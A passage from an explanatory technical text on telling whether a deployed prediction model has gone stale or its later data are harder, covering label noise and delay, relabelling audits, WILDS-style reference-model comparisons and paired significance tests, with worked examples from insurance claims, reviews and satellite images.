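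Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, developed methods for training on labels whose error rate varies over time. Their examples include self-reported drinking, whose accuracy is often seasonal, and clinical notes written during busy periods. On one dataset of wearable-sensor readings, with 30% of labels wrong on average, their best method was 95.8% accurate, compared with 85.1% for the best method that assumed a constant error rate. The gap was nearly as large when the error rate was constant, so most of it may be unrelated to changes in the error rate. In a better test, they used the same training method with either the true error rate at each moment or its average, and the average consistently gave worse results. The researchers added all of these errors themselves. *TimeLAVA* (2026), which tested ways to find the affected stretches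 of data, also used added errors, so neither study shows how often error rates drift in practice.

### Two redefined outcomes in insurance claims

The insurance-claims study by Ji and colleagues includes two cases where the way an outcome was recorded changed. The first involves the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function that laboratories calculate from a blood test. A value below 60 suggests moderate kidney disease. Between 2017 and 2018, most laboratories in the data switched from the MDRD formula to the CKD-EPI formula, and each formula had its own codes in the records.

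A model trained in 2017 to predict a low MDRD result could correctly identify a patient with failing kidneys in 2018 and still be counted as wrong, because the laboratory had recorded the low result under CKD-EPI. The 2017 model for low CKD-EPI results had learned from the few laboratories that switched early, and it missed many of the low results that the other laboratories reported in 2018.

The study's test flagged four of the six eGFR outcomes as shifted. When the researchers merged the six into one outcome, the share of patients with a low result stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1% over the years. The 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 on 2018 data. Merging doesn't make the labels perfectly consistent, because the eGFR formulas can put the same blood sample on different sides of 60, but the similar AUCs suggest that little of the inconsistency remained.

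The second case is harder to interpret. The share of patients who had an inpatient consultation, in which a hospital doctor asks another doctor for advice, fell from 0.52% in 2018 to 0.35% in 2019. Among patients with congestive heart failure, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. On 2019 data, the 2018 model had an AUC of 0.741 and a model trained on 2019 data had 0.760. Ji and colleagues traced the change to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The rate dropped from 1.3% to 0.4% among patients in Medicare plans and stayed at 0.4% among other patients. They described the shift as a change in clinical practice and attributed it to a change in reimbursement policy.

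The insurer's notice suggests that much of the change may have been in billing. The study thanks staff at Independence Blue Cross, a Pennsylvania insurer, for its data. The insurer's *Reimbursement position for consultation codes (Medicare Advantage)* (2018) says that it stopped paying for consultation codes in its private Medicare plans on August 1, 2018, and told doctors to bill the same visits under other codes, such as those for an initial hospital visit, although the study puts the policy change in March. Traditional Medicare had made the same switch in 2010, according to *Questions and Answers on Reporting Physician Consultation Services* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, which left private Medicare plans to set their own policies.

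Because the study defined the outcome by five consultation codes, the recorded rate would have fallen even if doctors had consulted each other as often as before. An analyst could test this by checking whether initial hospital visits rose among Medicare patients as recorded consultations fell. Merging the codes is harder than in the kidney case, because admitting doctors also bill initial hospital visits. The insurer asked admitting doctors to add a marker to their claims, which might help separate their visits from consultations.

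The company made a similar change for its commercial members on April 15, 2020, according to Independence Blue Cross' *Reminder* (2021). That was early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when an analyst could easily have blamed the virus for a sudden fall in consultations.

### Outcomes not yet recorded

A lender that checks last month's loans will find almost no defaults, because borrowers haven't had time to miss payments. If it labels every loan without a recorded default as repaid, many of these labels will be wrong. Papers on online advertising, where a purchase may follow a click by days or weeks, call such cases "fake negatives". *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a recorded label may later change from negative to positive, but not the reverse.

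The model from the previous section flags 80% of positives and 5% of negatives. Out of 10,000 cases with a base rate of 10%, it flags 1,250, of which 800 are truly positive. If only half of the positives have been recorded so far, and flagged ones are recorded no sooner than others, only 400 of the flagged cases count as positive. Measured precision is then 32% instead of 64%, and measured accuracy is 90.5% instead of 93.5%. Because the recorded base rate is 5%, an analyst might suspect label shift and reweight to 10%. That raises precision to only 50%, and the analyst would wrongly blame the model for the remaining 14 points.

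*Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) defines a cohort as a group of cases that began in the same period, and its maturity as the share of its eventual outcomes already recorded. A cohort's recorded rate is its true rate multiplied by its maturity. The paper proves that under this kind of delay, some common methods for detecting drift get worse as the sample grows, because with enough data they correctly detect that the newest cohort is different, but the difference is due to its age rather than drift. On US mortgages, classifiers trained on the labels available at the time predicted default rates that were typically about 60% too low for the six newest years of loans.

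Analysts can estimate maturity from older cohorts and divide by it to correct the labels. In a preregistered replication, this correction reduced the error in predicted rates by 73% on small-business loans and by 91% on federal civil cases. On mortgages, the reduction was only 18% to 42% at the points tested between 2006 and 2012, around the housing crisis. The correction also cut ADWIN's false alarms about falling default rates from 15 to between 2 and 4, but this automatic drift detector then missed more real changes.

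A simpler solution is to compare both periods at the same label age. If the later period's labels are 60 days old, the analyst scores the earlier period using only outcomes recorded within 60 days, which requires dated records. The analyst can also wait for more outcomes to be recorded. In the evaluation for *TWICE* (2026), a method for predicting purchases, every test click had a full 30 days of follow-up. According to Solozobov, payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating fraud models.

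Comparing the two periods at equal age is fair only if outcomes arrive at the same speed in both. Yin and colleagues give an example of a cohort whose outcomes arrive 30% faster than usual. Its seven-year rate is 10% below normal, but after two years it looks 7% above normal. An analyst can rarely tell the speed from a single early snapshot. In this example, an analyst who didn't know the speed would need 58 times as much data to be as precise as one who did.

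Waiting for labels can also make a model less accurate. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied models that retrain continuously on correct labels that arrive late. On the task of identifying where photographs were taken, accuracy was 20.2% with no delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 training steps.

### The relabelling audit

An audit can start with the existing records, which requires no new labels. The analyst lists every code that defines the outcome, plots each code's monthly frequency, and looks for one that falls as another rises. Splitting the plots by insurer, site or laboratory helps because a rule usually applies to only some of them. The analyst can also search policy notices. Independence Blue Cross, for example, announced its 2018 change three months in advance. Implausible frequencies are another clue. Ji and colleagues traced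 an unreasonable number of abnormally low laboratory results to zeros recorded in place of missing values.

If the codes and label ages match, the analyst can draw perhaps 500 random cases from each period and have annotators relabel them without seeing the dates, the old labels or the model's predictions. The same annotators should label both samples, shuffled together, under one set of guidelines and within a short time, so that any change in their habits affects both periods equally.

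The analyst then scores the deployed model twice on each sample, against the old labels and the new ones. In the example of random label errors, if the new labels are correct, the model would score about 88.4% on the earlier sample with the old labels and 90% with the new ones. On the later sample, it would score 83.6% and 90%. The gap would grow from 1.6 points to 6.4, so label errors would account for 4.8 points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1.4. Unlike the inverse formula, this comparison works even if label errors coincide with the model's errors.

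Checking more of the doubtful labels can make the audit more efficient, as long as the analyst weights the results by each group's share of the data. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, had two sources for each label. A listener's checks put label accuracy at 99.3% where the sources agreed (62.3% of the test set) and at 93.5% elsewhere. The weighted average is 97.1%. Three of the listener's 197 checks turned out to be wrong.

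For this reason at least two annotators should label part of the sample independently. Their agreement also helps explain any change in the labels. If they agree less on the later cases than on the earlier ones, even under the same guidelines and in the same week, the later cases are probably more ambiguous, and a decline in the original annotators' care is not the whole explanation.

Software that searches for wrong labels is cheaper, but it tends to miss the subtle ones. On CIFAR-100N, the method in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* found 54% of the labels that named a class from the wrong group, but only 28% of those that named the wrong class within the right group. It could therefore miss a new annotator's errors on borderline cases.

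When a label records an event, such as a loan default, reviewers can check a sample from each period against the original source, such as the payment ledger, using the same definition of default for both periods. They can't relabel these cases from the loan applications, which don't show whether the borrower later defaulted.

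## The WILDS argument for comparing models on the same later data

If sampling error, the base rate and the labels don't explain a drop, the analyst still has to find out whether the deployed model has become wrong or the later cases are harder for any model. One way is to train a reference model wholly or partly on later data and score both models on the same later test set. If the reference model does much better, the deployed model has room to improve. If it does about as badly, the later cases are probably harder, at least for models of that kind.

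Researchers commonly measure the effect of distribution shift by scoring one model on held-out data of the kind it learned from and then on the new data. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, so the change in score mixes that difference with the effect of the shift. In the wheat example from the first section, a detector trained on European fields might do worse on North American ones only because the wheat there is denser. Koh and colleagues made this argument when they built WILDS, and they therefore keep the test data fixed and change the training data.

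### Five in-distribution settings

In-distribution performance is a model's score when its training and test data come from the same distribution. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to measure it. In the table, "earlier" means the data the deployed model learned from and "later" means the data in question, although most WILDS datasets are divided by place or source, not time.

| Setting | Training data | Test data | Holds later test data fixed? |
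|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Later | Later | Yes |
| Mixed-to-test | Earlier and later | Later | Yes |
| Train-to-train | Earlier | Earlier | No |
| Average | Earlier | All groups, not just the worst | No |
| Random split | Both, shuffled | Both, shuffled | No |

The test-to-test comparison is the cleanest, but it is fair only if the model trained on later data has as many training cases as the deployed model had. None of the ten WILDS datasets had enough later cases, so Koh and colleagues used it only on datasets they considered and rejected.

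Mixed-to-test needs fewer later labels. The analyst replaces part of the earlier training data with later data, keeping the total the same. The model has to fit both periods, so it may do worse on later cases than a model that fits only those. But if it does well on both periods, a single model can handle both.

Train-to-train requires no new model. In monitoring, it means using the deployed model's earlier score as the baseline, which gives the raw drop. Koh and colleagues accept this comparison when sources were assigned to the sets at random. For example, they randomly divided thousands of code repositories, so neither set should be harder on average. This reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons over time, because months can't be randomly assigned to be earlier or later.

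The average setting compares a model's score over all groups with its score on a group where it does poorly. On Amazon reviews, a model that predicted star ratings from text was 71.9% accurate overall but only 53.8% accurate for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Koh and colleagues point out that some of that gap may exist because some reviewers' text contains little information about their rating. They had too few reviews per reviewer to check this with a reference model.

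A random split shuffles all the data before dividing it, so its test set contains cases from both periods. A score on that test set isn't comparable with a score on later cases alone.

Only four of the ten gaps in the paper's main results come from comparing models on the same test data. Koh and colleagues also lacked this comparison for a driving dataset, which they left out because they saw no substantial drop. A model that recognised objects in street scenes was 87.9% accurate in New York, where it was trained, and 86.9% accurate in California. By the paper's argument, these scores can't rule out a harmful shift, because the Californian images might have been easier and there was no reference model to compare against.

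### The raw drop in two parts

Write E for the deployed model's earlier score, D for its later score and R for the reference model's score on the later test set. The raw drop is E − D. Adding and subtracting R gives

E − D = (R − D) + (E − R)

The first bracket is the controlled gap, which is how much better the reference model performs on the same later cases. The second is the difficulty change, which compares two models, each on data from its own period, and can be negative.

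For losses, where lower is better, the signs reverse. In the two-group example from the first section, with a perfect new model as the reference, the rise of 0.080 consists of a controlled gap of 0.006 and a difficulty change of 0.074.

One WILDS dataset, FMoW, applies this to a real change over time. The task is to assign satellite images to 62 categories of building or land use. Koh and colleagues trained a model on images from before 2013. It was 59.7% accurate on other images from those years and 53.0% accurate on images from 2016 onwards. A model with an equally large training set that included images from 2013 to 2018 was 57.4% accurate on the later images. So

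6.7 = 4.4 + 2.3

About two thirds of the drop went away when the training set included recent images. Koh and colleagues found no sharp change after a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014. Accuracy declined gradually, to 11.6 points below its earlier level by 2017, so a single technical fault is an unlikely cause.

The paper's main metric for this dataset is accuracy in the worst of five world regions, which fell much further:

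26.0 = 16.3 + 9.7

The worst region differed between the two periods. Africa's accuracy was 69.1% on the earlier images, above the worst region's 58.3%, and 32.3% on the later ones, a raw drop of 36.8 points. The reference model scored at least 48.6% in every region, so its lead in Africa was at least 16.3 points, and Africa's difficulty change was at most 20.5 points. An analyst who tracks "the worst segment" can avoid comparing different segments by choosing one first and comparing all three scores on it.

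### Similar drops, different causes

The same calculation works for datasets divided by place, experiment or product. The table gives five cases, in percentage points, where "home" means the kind of data the first model was trained on.

| Task | Home score | Score on new data | Reference score | Raw drop | Controlled gap | Difficulty change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads, new continents | 77.1 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 27.5 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
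| Cell images, new experiments | 35.9 | 29.9 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 9.9 | −3.9 |
| Clothing reviews | 75.4 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 0.2 | 7.8 | −7.6 |
| MAX binding, liver | 68.3 | 45.0 | 57.6 | 23.3 | 12.6 | 10.7 |
| MAX binding, GM12878 cells | 69.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 22.9 | 2.9 | 20.0 |

The wheat figures support the original example. About half of the drop remained when the detector's training set included images from the same fields as the test set. Koh and colleagues write that, in general, the lower scores of their mixed-trained models are not due to harder test sets, but that claim is too strong for wheat.

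The deployed model's score alone is a poor guide to the effect of distribution shift. The European detector had similarly low scores on two sets of photographs from Maricopa in the US, 17.9% and 16.0%, but the reference detector scored 48.9% on the first and 34.7% on the second. Koh and colleagues explain that strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves made the Maricopa images hard for both detectors. In Saskatoon, Canada, the reference detector scored 78.3%, only 1.2 percentage points above the European detector's 77.1%.

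In the cell-image task, a model has to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received. The difficulty change is negative, so the raw drop is smaller than the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues attribute the negative change mainly to a slightly easier mix of cell types in the new experiments. But the shares of the four cell types differ between the two sets by about 2 percentage points in total, which can change average accuracy by at most 2 points. The other 1.9 points must come from something else, perhaps experiments that were easier for other reasons.

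In an extreme case, a model trained on reviews of books, films, home goods and electronics was about as accurate on clothing reviews as on its own categories. An analyst who watched only its accuracy would have seen nothing wrong, but a model trained on clothing reviews scored almost 8 points higher on them.

### Two review datasets whose scores did not fall

Koh and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern over time. They trained a model on a million Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Its accuracy was 75.0% on the earlier years and 76.0% on the later ones. They also trained a model on Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2019. Its accuracy was 71.4% on the earlier years and 76.0% on the later ones.

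The paper lists the earlier figures under "Train", and neither dataset has a held-out set from the earlier years, so the figures may be scores on the training reviews. Models usually do better on cases they have trained on. If that happened here, accuracy on unseen reviews from the earlier years would have been even lower, and the real improvement would have been larger.

The controlled gap doesn't use the earlier score, so this problem doesn't affect it. The next table shows how many points better the models trained on later reviews did in each test year.

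| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Yelp | −0.6 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

These gaps come from the paper's yearly accuracies, which don't match its text in two places. The text gives Yelp's 2018 gap as 3.1 points, but the accuracies are 79.6% and 76.7%, a difference of 2.9 points, and rounding can't explain the mismatch. The text also places Amazon's largest gap in 2018 instead of 2017. Neither error changes the conclusion that the gaps are modest.

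Averaged over the test years and taken at face value, the Amazon scores give a raw drop of −1.0 (0.9 − 1.9), and the Yelp scores give a raw drop of −4.6 (about 1.5 − 6.1). In both cases, later reviews seem to have been easier to classify, which more than offset the older model's disadvantage.

Gaps this small are measurable because both models are tested on the same reviews. Only reviews that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. If that happens on 10% of 4,000 reviews, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.10/4,000), or 0.5 points, compared with almost 1 point for scores from two separate samples of that size. Over all 20,000 Amazon reviews it would be about 0.2 points, so an average gap of 0.9 points is unlikely to be due to chance in which reviews were sampled. The measured change in difficulty doesn't have this smaller error, because it compares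 scores on different cases.

The Yelp gaps are larger in later years, as expected if the older model were going out of date. The Amazon gap appears in the first test year and hardly grows, which looks less like steady ageing. It could reflect a change around 2014 or some lasting difference between the two training sets. The reference models were also trained on reviews written after many of the test reviews, which is acceptable for a diagnosis made afterwards, but nobody could have used such a model in 2014.

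### When training on the worst-served group does not help

Koh and colleagues also used reference models to study gaps between groups. In a 2021 post about the benchmark, the Stanford AI Lab wrote that the team left out some datasets because the disparities in them "arose from factors beyond distribution shifts".

One of these datasets records New York police stops of pedestrians suspected of carrying a weapon between 2009 and 2012. The task is to predict, from what officers could observe before a stop, whether they would find a weapon, which they did in 3.5% of stops. Koh and colleagues measured precision at a threshold that caught 60% of all weapons. A logistic regression trained on stops of all pedestrians had a precision of 36.2% for white pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. An equally large model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better for that group, with a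 precision of 13.1%. Training only on stops in the Bronx, the borough where the original model performed worst, didn't help there either. Precision was 7.4%, compared with 7.5% for the model trained on all stops.

Black pedestrians accounted for about 64% of the training stops, so the low precision for these groups did not come from a shortage of relevant training data. Koh and colleagues inferred that outcomes were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and suggested that better predictions might need additional features.

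The first conclusion is stronger than the second, because precision depends on the base rate. The paper cites earlier research finding that Black pedestrians stopped on this suspicion were one-fifth as likely as white ones to have a weapon. If a model had the same true and false positive rates in both groups, the odds that a flagged person had a weapon would then differ by a factor of about five. The odds in the results, 0.362/0.638 = 0.57 and 0.135/0.865 = 0.16, differ by a factor of 3.6. If the fivefold difference holds in these data, the difference in base rates alone could explain the whole disparity in precision, without noisier outcomes. A more flexible model than logistic regression might also have benefited from training on the group's own data.

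The second dataset concerns MAX, a protein that attaches to DNA and helps switch genes on or off. The task is to predict where it attaches in a given type of cell, using the DNA sequence and a measurement of how accessible each stretch of DNA is. The score is average precision. A model trained on other cell types scored 68.3 on those types and 45.0 on liver cells. A model trained on liver cells scored 57.6 on the same liver data, so

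23.3 = 12.6 + 10.7

Here, training on liver cells recovered a little over half of the drop. Noise plausibly explains part of the rest, because the liver data came from a human donor's tissue and was lower in quality than data from many long-established laboratory cell lines.

For another cell type, GM12878, the raw drop was almost the same, at 22.9 points, but the controlled gap was only 2.9, so replacing the training data would have achieved little. The remaining 20.0 points could come from noise, but also from rarer positives, which tend to lower average precision on their own. MAX attaches to 0.19% of the tested positions in GM12878 cells, compared with 0.42% to 0.65% in the other types.

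### Why the difficulty change is not a measure of noise

The split into irreducible and excess error shows what each part of the raw drop contains. Let the irreducible error be B₁ in the earlier period and B₂ in the later one. Let the deployed model's excess error be e₁ and then e₂, and let the reference model's excess error on the later data be f. The three losses are B₁ + e₁, B₂ + e₂ and B₂ + f. Subtracting them gives

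controlled gap = e₂ − f

difficulty change = (B₂ − B₁) + (f − e₁)

The later irreducible error cancels out of the controlled gap, which is the main advantage of using the same test data. Since f can't be negative, the deployed model's excess error is at least as large as the controlled gap, apart from sampling error. A clear gap is therefore evidence of error that a better model could remove. If the gap is zero, this reference model didn't remove any error, but another model still might.

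The difficulty change equals the change in irreducible error only if the reference model fits the later data exactly as well as the deployed model fitted the earlier data. Otherwise it also includes the difference in fit. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) similarly divides the difference in loss between two groups of people into differences in noise, bias (error from the model type's limits) and variance (error from the particular training sample). Two periods can differ in the same three ways. According to *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), noise and bias often can't be estimated directly.

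Even the B₂ − B₁ part isn't purely label noise, because real unpredictability, the mix of cases and the available inputs affect it too.

### What makes a reference model too weak

Any weakness in the reference model raises f, which moves part of the loss from the controlled gap to the difficulty change. The most common weakness is probably a lack of later data. In the two-group example, suppose the reference model estimates each group's outcome probability from n later cases. Its average excess error is about

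(0.16 + 0.25)/n = 0.41/n

because the squared error of each estimate is the group's variance divided by its number of cases, and the group shares cancel out. With 1,000 cases this is 0.0004, and the measured gap is close to the true 0.006. With 68 cases the gap disappears, and with 50 the reference model does worse on average than the outdated one. This model has only two numbers to estimate. Larger models usually need far more data, and the ResNet-18 in Khorasani and colleagues' experiment still had measurable excess error after 40,000 images.

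Koh and colleagues had this problem with Amazon product categories. They found little or no controlled gap for many categories, but some of the reference models had much smaller training sets, so they did not rule out real drops. An analyst can check for this by training another model on a sample of earlier data as small as the later sample, then comparing it with the reference model on the later test set. This separates the effect of the training data's age from the effect of its amount.

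Mixed training can also hide part of the gap. If half the training data in the two-group example come from each period, a model that ignores dates learns the pooled probability for group A:

(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.143

The later probability is 0.2, so predicting 0.143 leaves an excess error of 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.143)² = 0.002, and the controlled gap is 0.004 instead of 0.006. If only the mix of cases had changed, combining the periods would not have added any error, because the same predictions would be right for both.

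In another WILDS dataset, models look for tumour tissue in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Koh and colleagues built the reference models by adding one of that hospital's ten slides to the training set. Average accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The original models were 93.2% accurate on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data, which leaves a difficulty change of 10.3 points. Adding more slides might well have reduced that figure, and the paper describes 82.9% as a likely underestimate.

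Accuracy also varied widely between training runs. The ten reference models differed only in their random seeds, yet their accuracies had a standard deviation of 9.8 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about one run in nine would have fallen below 71.0%. An analyst who trained only one reference model could have concluded there was nothing to gain. Training several is a simple precaution, at least where runs vary this much.

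A limited type of model can hide the gap even with plenty of data. Koh and colleagues saw signs of this with JUND, another protein that attaches to DNA. Models trained and tested on several cell types together had an average precision of 54.1, compared with 62.4 for models trained and tested on one type at a time. They concluded that either the type of model or its inputs were too limited to fit all the cell types at once. A reference model trained on mixed data would have the same limitation.

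Using a more powerful type of model for the reference creates the opposite problem, because some of its lead may come from the better method instead of the newer data. To separate these two effects, the analyst can also train the more powerful type on earlier data and score it on the later test set.

For the main WILDS comparisons, Koh and colleagues chose training settings that worked well for the original models on shifted data, then used the same settings for the reference models. They note that this makes the reported gaps slightly too small.

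Noisy labels reduce the gap in two ways. If a share r of the test labels is wrong at random, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2r, according to the accuracy formula from the previous section. With 8% of labels wrong, a true lead of 4 points (94% against 90%) is measured as 3.4 points. Random errors can also make the reference model's predictions worse, because it learns from the later labels, while the deployed model learned from the cleaner earlier ones. A consistent change in labelling widens the gap instead, as the previous section explained.

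### When the controlled gap is too large or does not carry over

A reference model can also look better than it is if its training data overlap with the test set. In the cell-image task, the reference model trained on one image from each small well of cells and was scored on another image from the same well. It could have learned features of individual wells that would be useless in a new experiment. In the tumour task, Koh and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images from the added slide out of the test set. A bank could do the same by ensuring that no customer appears in both the later training data and the later test set.

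Finally, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) shows that the measured gap between two models depends on how the test cases are spread over levels of difficulty, as well as on how the models compare at each level. In the wheat data, the reference detector's lead ranged from 1.2 points in Saskatoon to 31.0 on one of the Maricopa sets. A test set with more images from Saskatoon would have given a smaller average gap for the same two detectors. If the controlled gap grows from one month to the next, the analyst should therefore compare it within groups of similar cases before concluding that the deployed model has got worse.

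## Repeating the comparison each period and deciding whether to retrain

A single controlled gap describes only one later period, which may have been unusual. Repeating the comparison shows whether the deployed model is falling further behind, which affects when it is worth replacing.

### A table of training and test periods

To repeat the comparison, an analyst can divide the labelled history into periods, train one model on each, and record in a table how every model scores on every later period. The training sets should be the same size, and the labels should be equally old when the analyst uses them. Each new period adds one row and one column to the table.

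Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, built such tables for four tasks. One task was finding the names of people, places and organisations in tweets, using 2,000 tweets from each year from 2014 to 2019. The table shows F1 for models built on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text.

| Test year | 2014 model | 2015 model | 2016 model | 2017 model | 2018 model |
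|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67.5 | – | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 69.4 | 72.0 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | – | – |
| 2018 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 68.6 | – |
| 2019 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

Each column follows one fixed model over time, as a monitoring chart does. The 2014 model scored 67.5 on the 2015 tweets and 77.8 on the 2019 tweets. The model didn't change, so the 2019 tweets must have been easier for it. The 2015, 2016 and 2017 models also gained about 10 points between 2018 and 2019.

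Each row compares models on the same tweets. In the 2019 row, the 2014 model scores 2.2 points below the 2018 model, so the 2014 model was out of date even in the year it scored highest.

The first score in each column comes from a one-year-old model. Comparing these scores holds the model's age constant, so most of the change comes from the difficulty of the test data. These scores rose by 12.5 points between 2015 and 2019, while the 2014 model's score rose by 10.3. The difference is again the 2.2-point gap. In the previous section's terms, the raw drop of −10.3 is the sum of a controlled gap of 2.2 and a difficulty change of −12.5.

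An older model's score can stay nearly flat over time even when a newer model would score much higher on the same data. When Agarwal and Nenkova used GloVe, an older way of representing words as numbers, the 2014 model's F1 fell only from 55.2 in 2015 to 54.1 in 2019. The 2018 model scored 63.0 on the same 2019 tweets, 8.9 points higher.

A row isolates staleness only if the training sets are equally good. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names. The 2018 model therefore had more examples to learn from, which may explain part of its lead. The 2016 GloVe model also beat the 2015 one by 5.5, 4.6 and 4.9 points on tweets from the next three years. Such a steady lead could reflect a lasting change in how people tweeted or a better training sample. One check is to score the 2014 and 2016 models on 2015 tweets, which are one year away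 from both. If the 2016 model scores clearly higher, its training data were probably better.

The data used to tune a model can also bias the comparison. Agarwal and Nenkova found that tuning on data from the test year could exaggerate the benefit of newer training data. They tuned each model on data from its own training period, since nobody has future data when training a model for use.

### Deterioration and adaptation

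Many studies of change over time fill in only the last row of this table, because they vary the training period but always test on the final period. Agarwal and Nenkova object that this design "cannot support any conclusions about temporal deterioration", because it scores each model only once. It also relies on a single test period, which may be unusual. Agarwal and Nenkova distinguish deterioration, a fall in a fixed model's score over time, from adaptation, the improvement in a given period from training on newer data.

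The objection is correct, but deterioration in this sense is the raw drop, which combines the effects of staleness and difficulty. A lender can use the columns to judge how far it can rely on the model's forecasts this year, whatever the reason for any decline, and the rows to judge whether a newer model would forecast better. The next table shows how far the two can differ, using the RoBERTa models for all four tasks. The last three tasks each cover 18 years, in three-year periods.

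| Task | Oldest model, first test | Oldest model, last test | Newest model, last test | Raw drop | Controlled gap | Difficulty change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | −10.3 | 2.2 | −12.5 |
| Capital letters in news text | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | −4.0 | 5.0 | −9.0 |
| Subject of news articles | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 | −2.4 |

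Someone who watched only the old model's score would have retrained the model that restores capital letters and not the sentiment model, even though retraining the sentiment model would have gained about four times as much. These scores are all types of F1, so changes in the base rate may account for part of the change in difficulty.

Agarwal and Nenkova also averaged the differences across each table and tested whether their median was zero. With RoBERTa, adaptation was statistically significant on all four tasks, but deterioration was significant only for the subject of news articles. The test is probably too lenient because it treats the ten differences in each table as independent. In the tweet table, for example, four of the ten adaptation differences are calculated by subtracting the same score, 77.8.

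### Testing a gap on the same cases

Suppose an analyst runs the deployed model and a reference model on the same 1,000 later cases. Only the reference model is right on 40 of them, and only the deployed model is right on 20. The gap is (40 − 20)/1,000, or 2 points, and its standard error is

√(40 + 20 − 20²/1,000)/1,000 = 0.0077

or about 0.8 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. In the earlier comparison of two separate months, a 2-point difference was inconclusive.

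The significance test uses only the 60 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur 1.3% of the time.

A permutation test extends this idea to metrics such as AUC, where single cases can't be counted as wins or losses. The analyst swaps the two models' predictions on a random selection of cases, recalculates the gap in the metric, and repeats this thousands of times. If few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, chance is unlikely to explain it.

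When customers contribute several cases each, the analyst has to swap all of a customer's predictions together. Suppose the 60 disagreements come from 15 customers, four from each, and 10 of these customers favour the reference model. The gap is still 2 points, but customers now split 10 to 5, and a split at least that uneven occurs by chance 30% of the time.

### The insurance-claims study

Ji and colleagues applied this kind of test to 242 medical outcomes, using claims from more than 1.6 million patients. They made five year-to-year comparisons for each laboratory result and procedure and three for each new diagnosis, which gives 1,010 tasks. Their comparison of each year's model with the previous year's has five steps:

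1. Train a logistic regression on each year's data, keeping all of a patient's records in the same part of the data (training, validation or test).
2. Drop tasks with too little data or poor models. At least 25 validation patients must have the outcome in each year, and each model must beat random ranking (an AUC of 0.5) on its own year. The current model must also beat the previous one on the current year's validation data, with a 90% confidence interval that excludes zero.
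3. Run a permutation test on the current year's test patients, with 2,000 random rounds of swapping.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tasks to 5%. It sorts the p-values of the m tested tasks from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/m, and flags every task up to that point.
5. Keep only tasks where the AUC gap exceeds 0.01, because with so many patients even a trivial gap can be statistically significant.

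The next table compares this procedure's 98 flags with the 72 from the simpler rule in the first section, which checks only for a raw drop.

| | Controlled test flags | Controlled test doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-drop rule flags | 37 | 35 |
| Raw-drop rule doesn't flag | 61 | 877 |

If the two rules were unrelated, they would flag about seven tasks in common. They flagged 37 in common, so a raw drop is some evidence that a model is out of date. Some of the disagreement may come from the controlled test, which can miss small gaps.

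Prothrombin time, the blood-clotting test from the first section, set off false alarms in 2018 and 2020. Retraining after each one would have cost money and gained almost nothing.

The raw-drop rule missed the 2020 colonoscopy shift because the old model's AUC rose. The shift probably involved more than the procedure becoming less common, which is the explanation Ji and colleagues give. A change in the base rate alone leaves the correct ranking of patients the same, so it shouldn't give a new model a much higher AUC. In April 2020, US guidelines advised postponing non-urgent care. The models had the month as an input, so one later trained on 2020 data could have learned which months had few colonoscopies.

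Of the 98 shifts, 62 occurred in 2020. Of the other 36, 32 were in laboratory results, including the kidney-function measures whose recording had changed. In ordinary years, diagnoses and procedures therefore rarely shifted enough to pass this test, at least from one year to the next.

Ji and colleagues also searched each task for a group of patients for whom the older model did worse, and found one in 93.0% of tasks. That figure probably overstates how common real shifts are, because the search could use the outcome to define the group. Suppose two equally good models forecast 30% and 40% for patients whose true risk is 35%. The higher forecast is closer for every patient who has the outcome, and the lower forecast is closer for every patient who doesn't. The search could therefore group patients with the outcome for whom the new model forecasts higher with patients without it for whom the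 new model forecasts lower. The new model will do better on such a group even in fresh data and without any shift.

### Wild-Time and TabReD

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects six prediction tasks whose data change over time. It compares each model's score on held-out data from its training period with its score on later data, and attributes the large drops to distribution shift rather than to the later data being harder to predict. This is the train-to-train comparison from the previous section, which can't support that conclusion.

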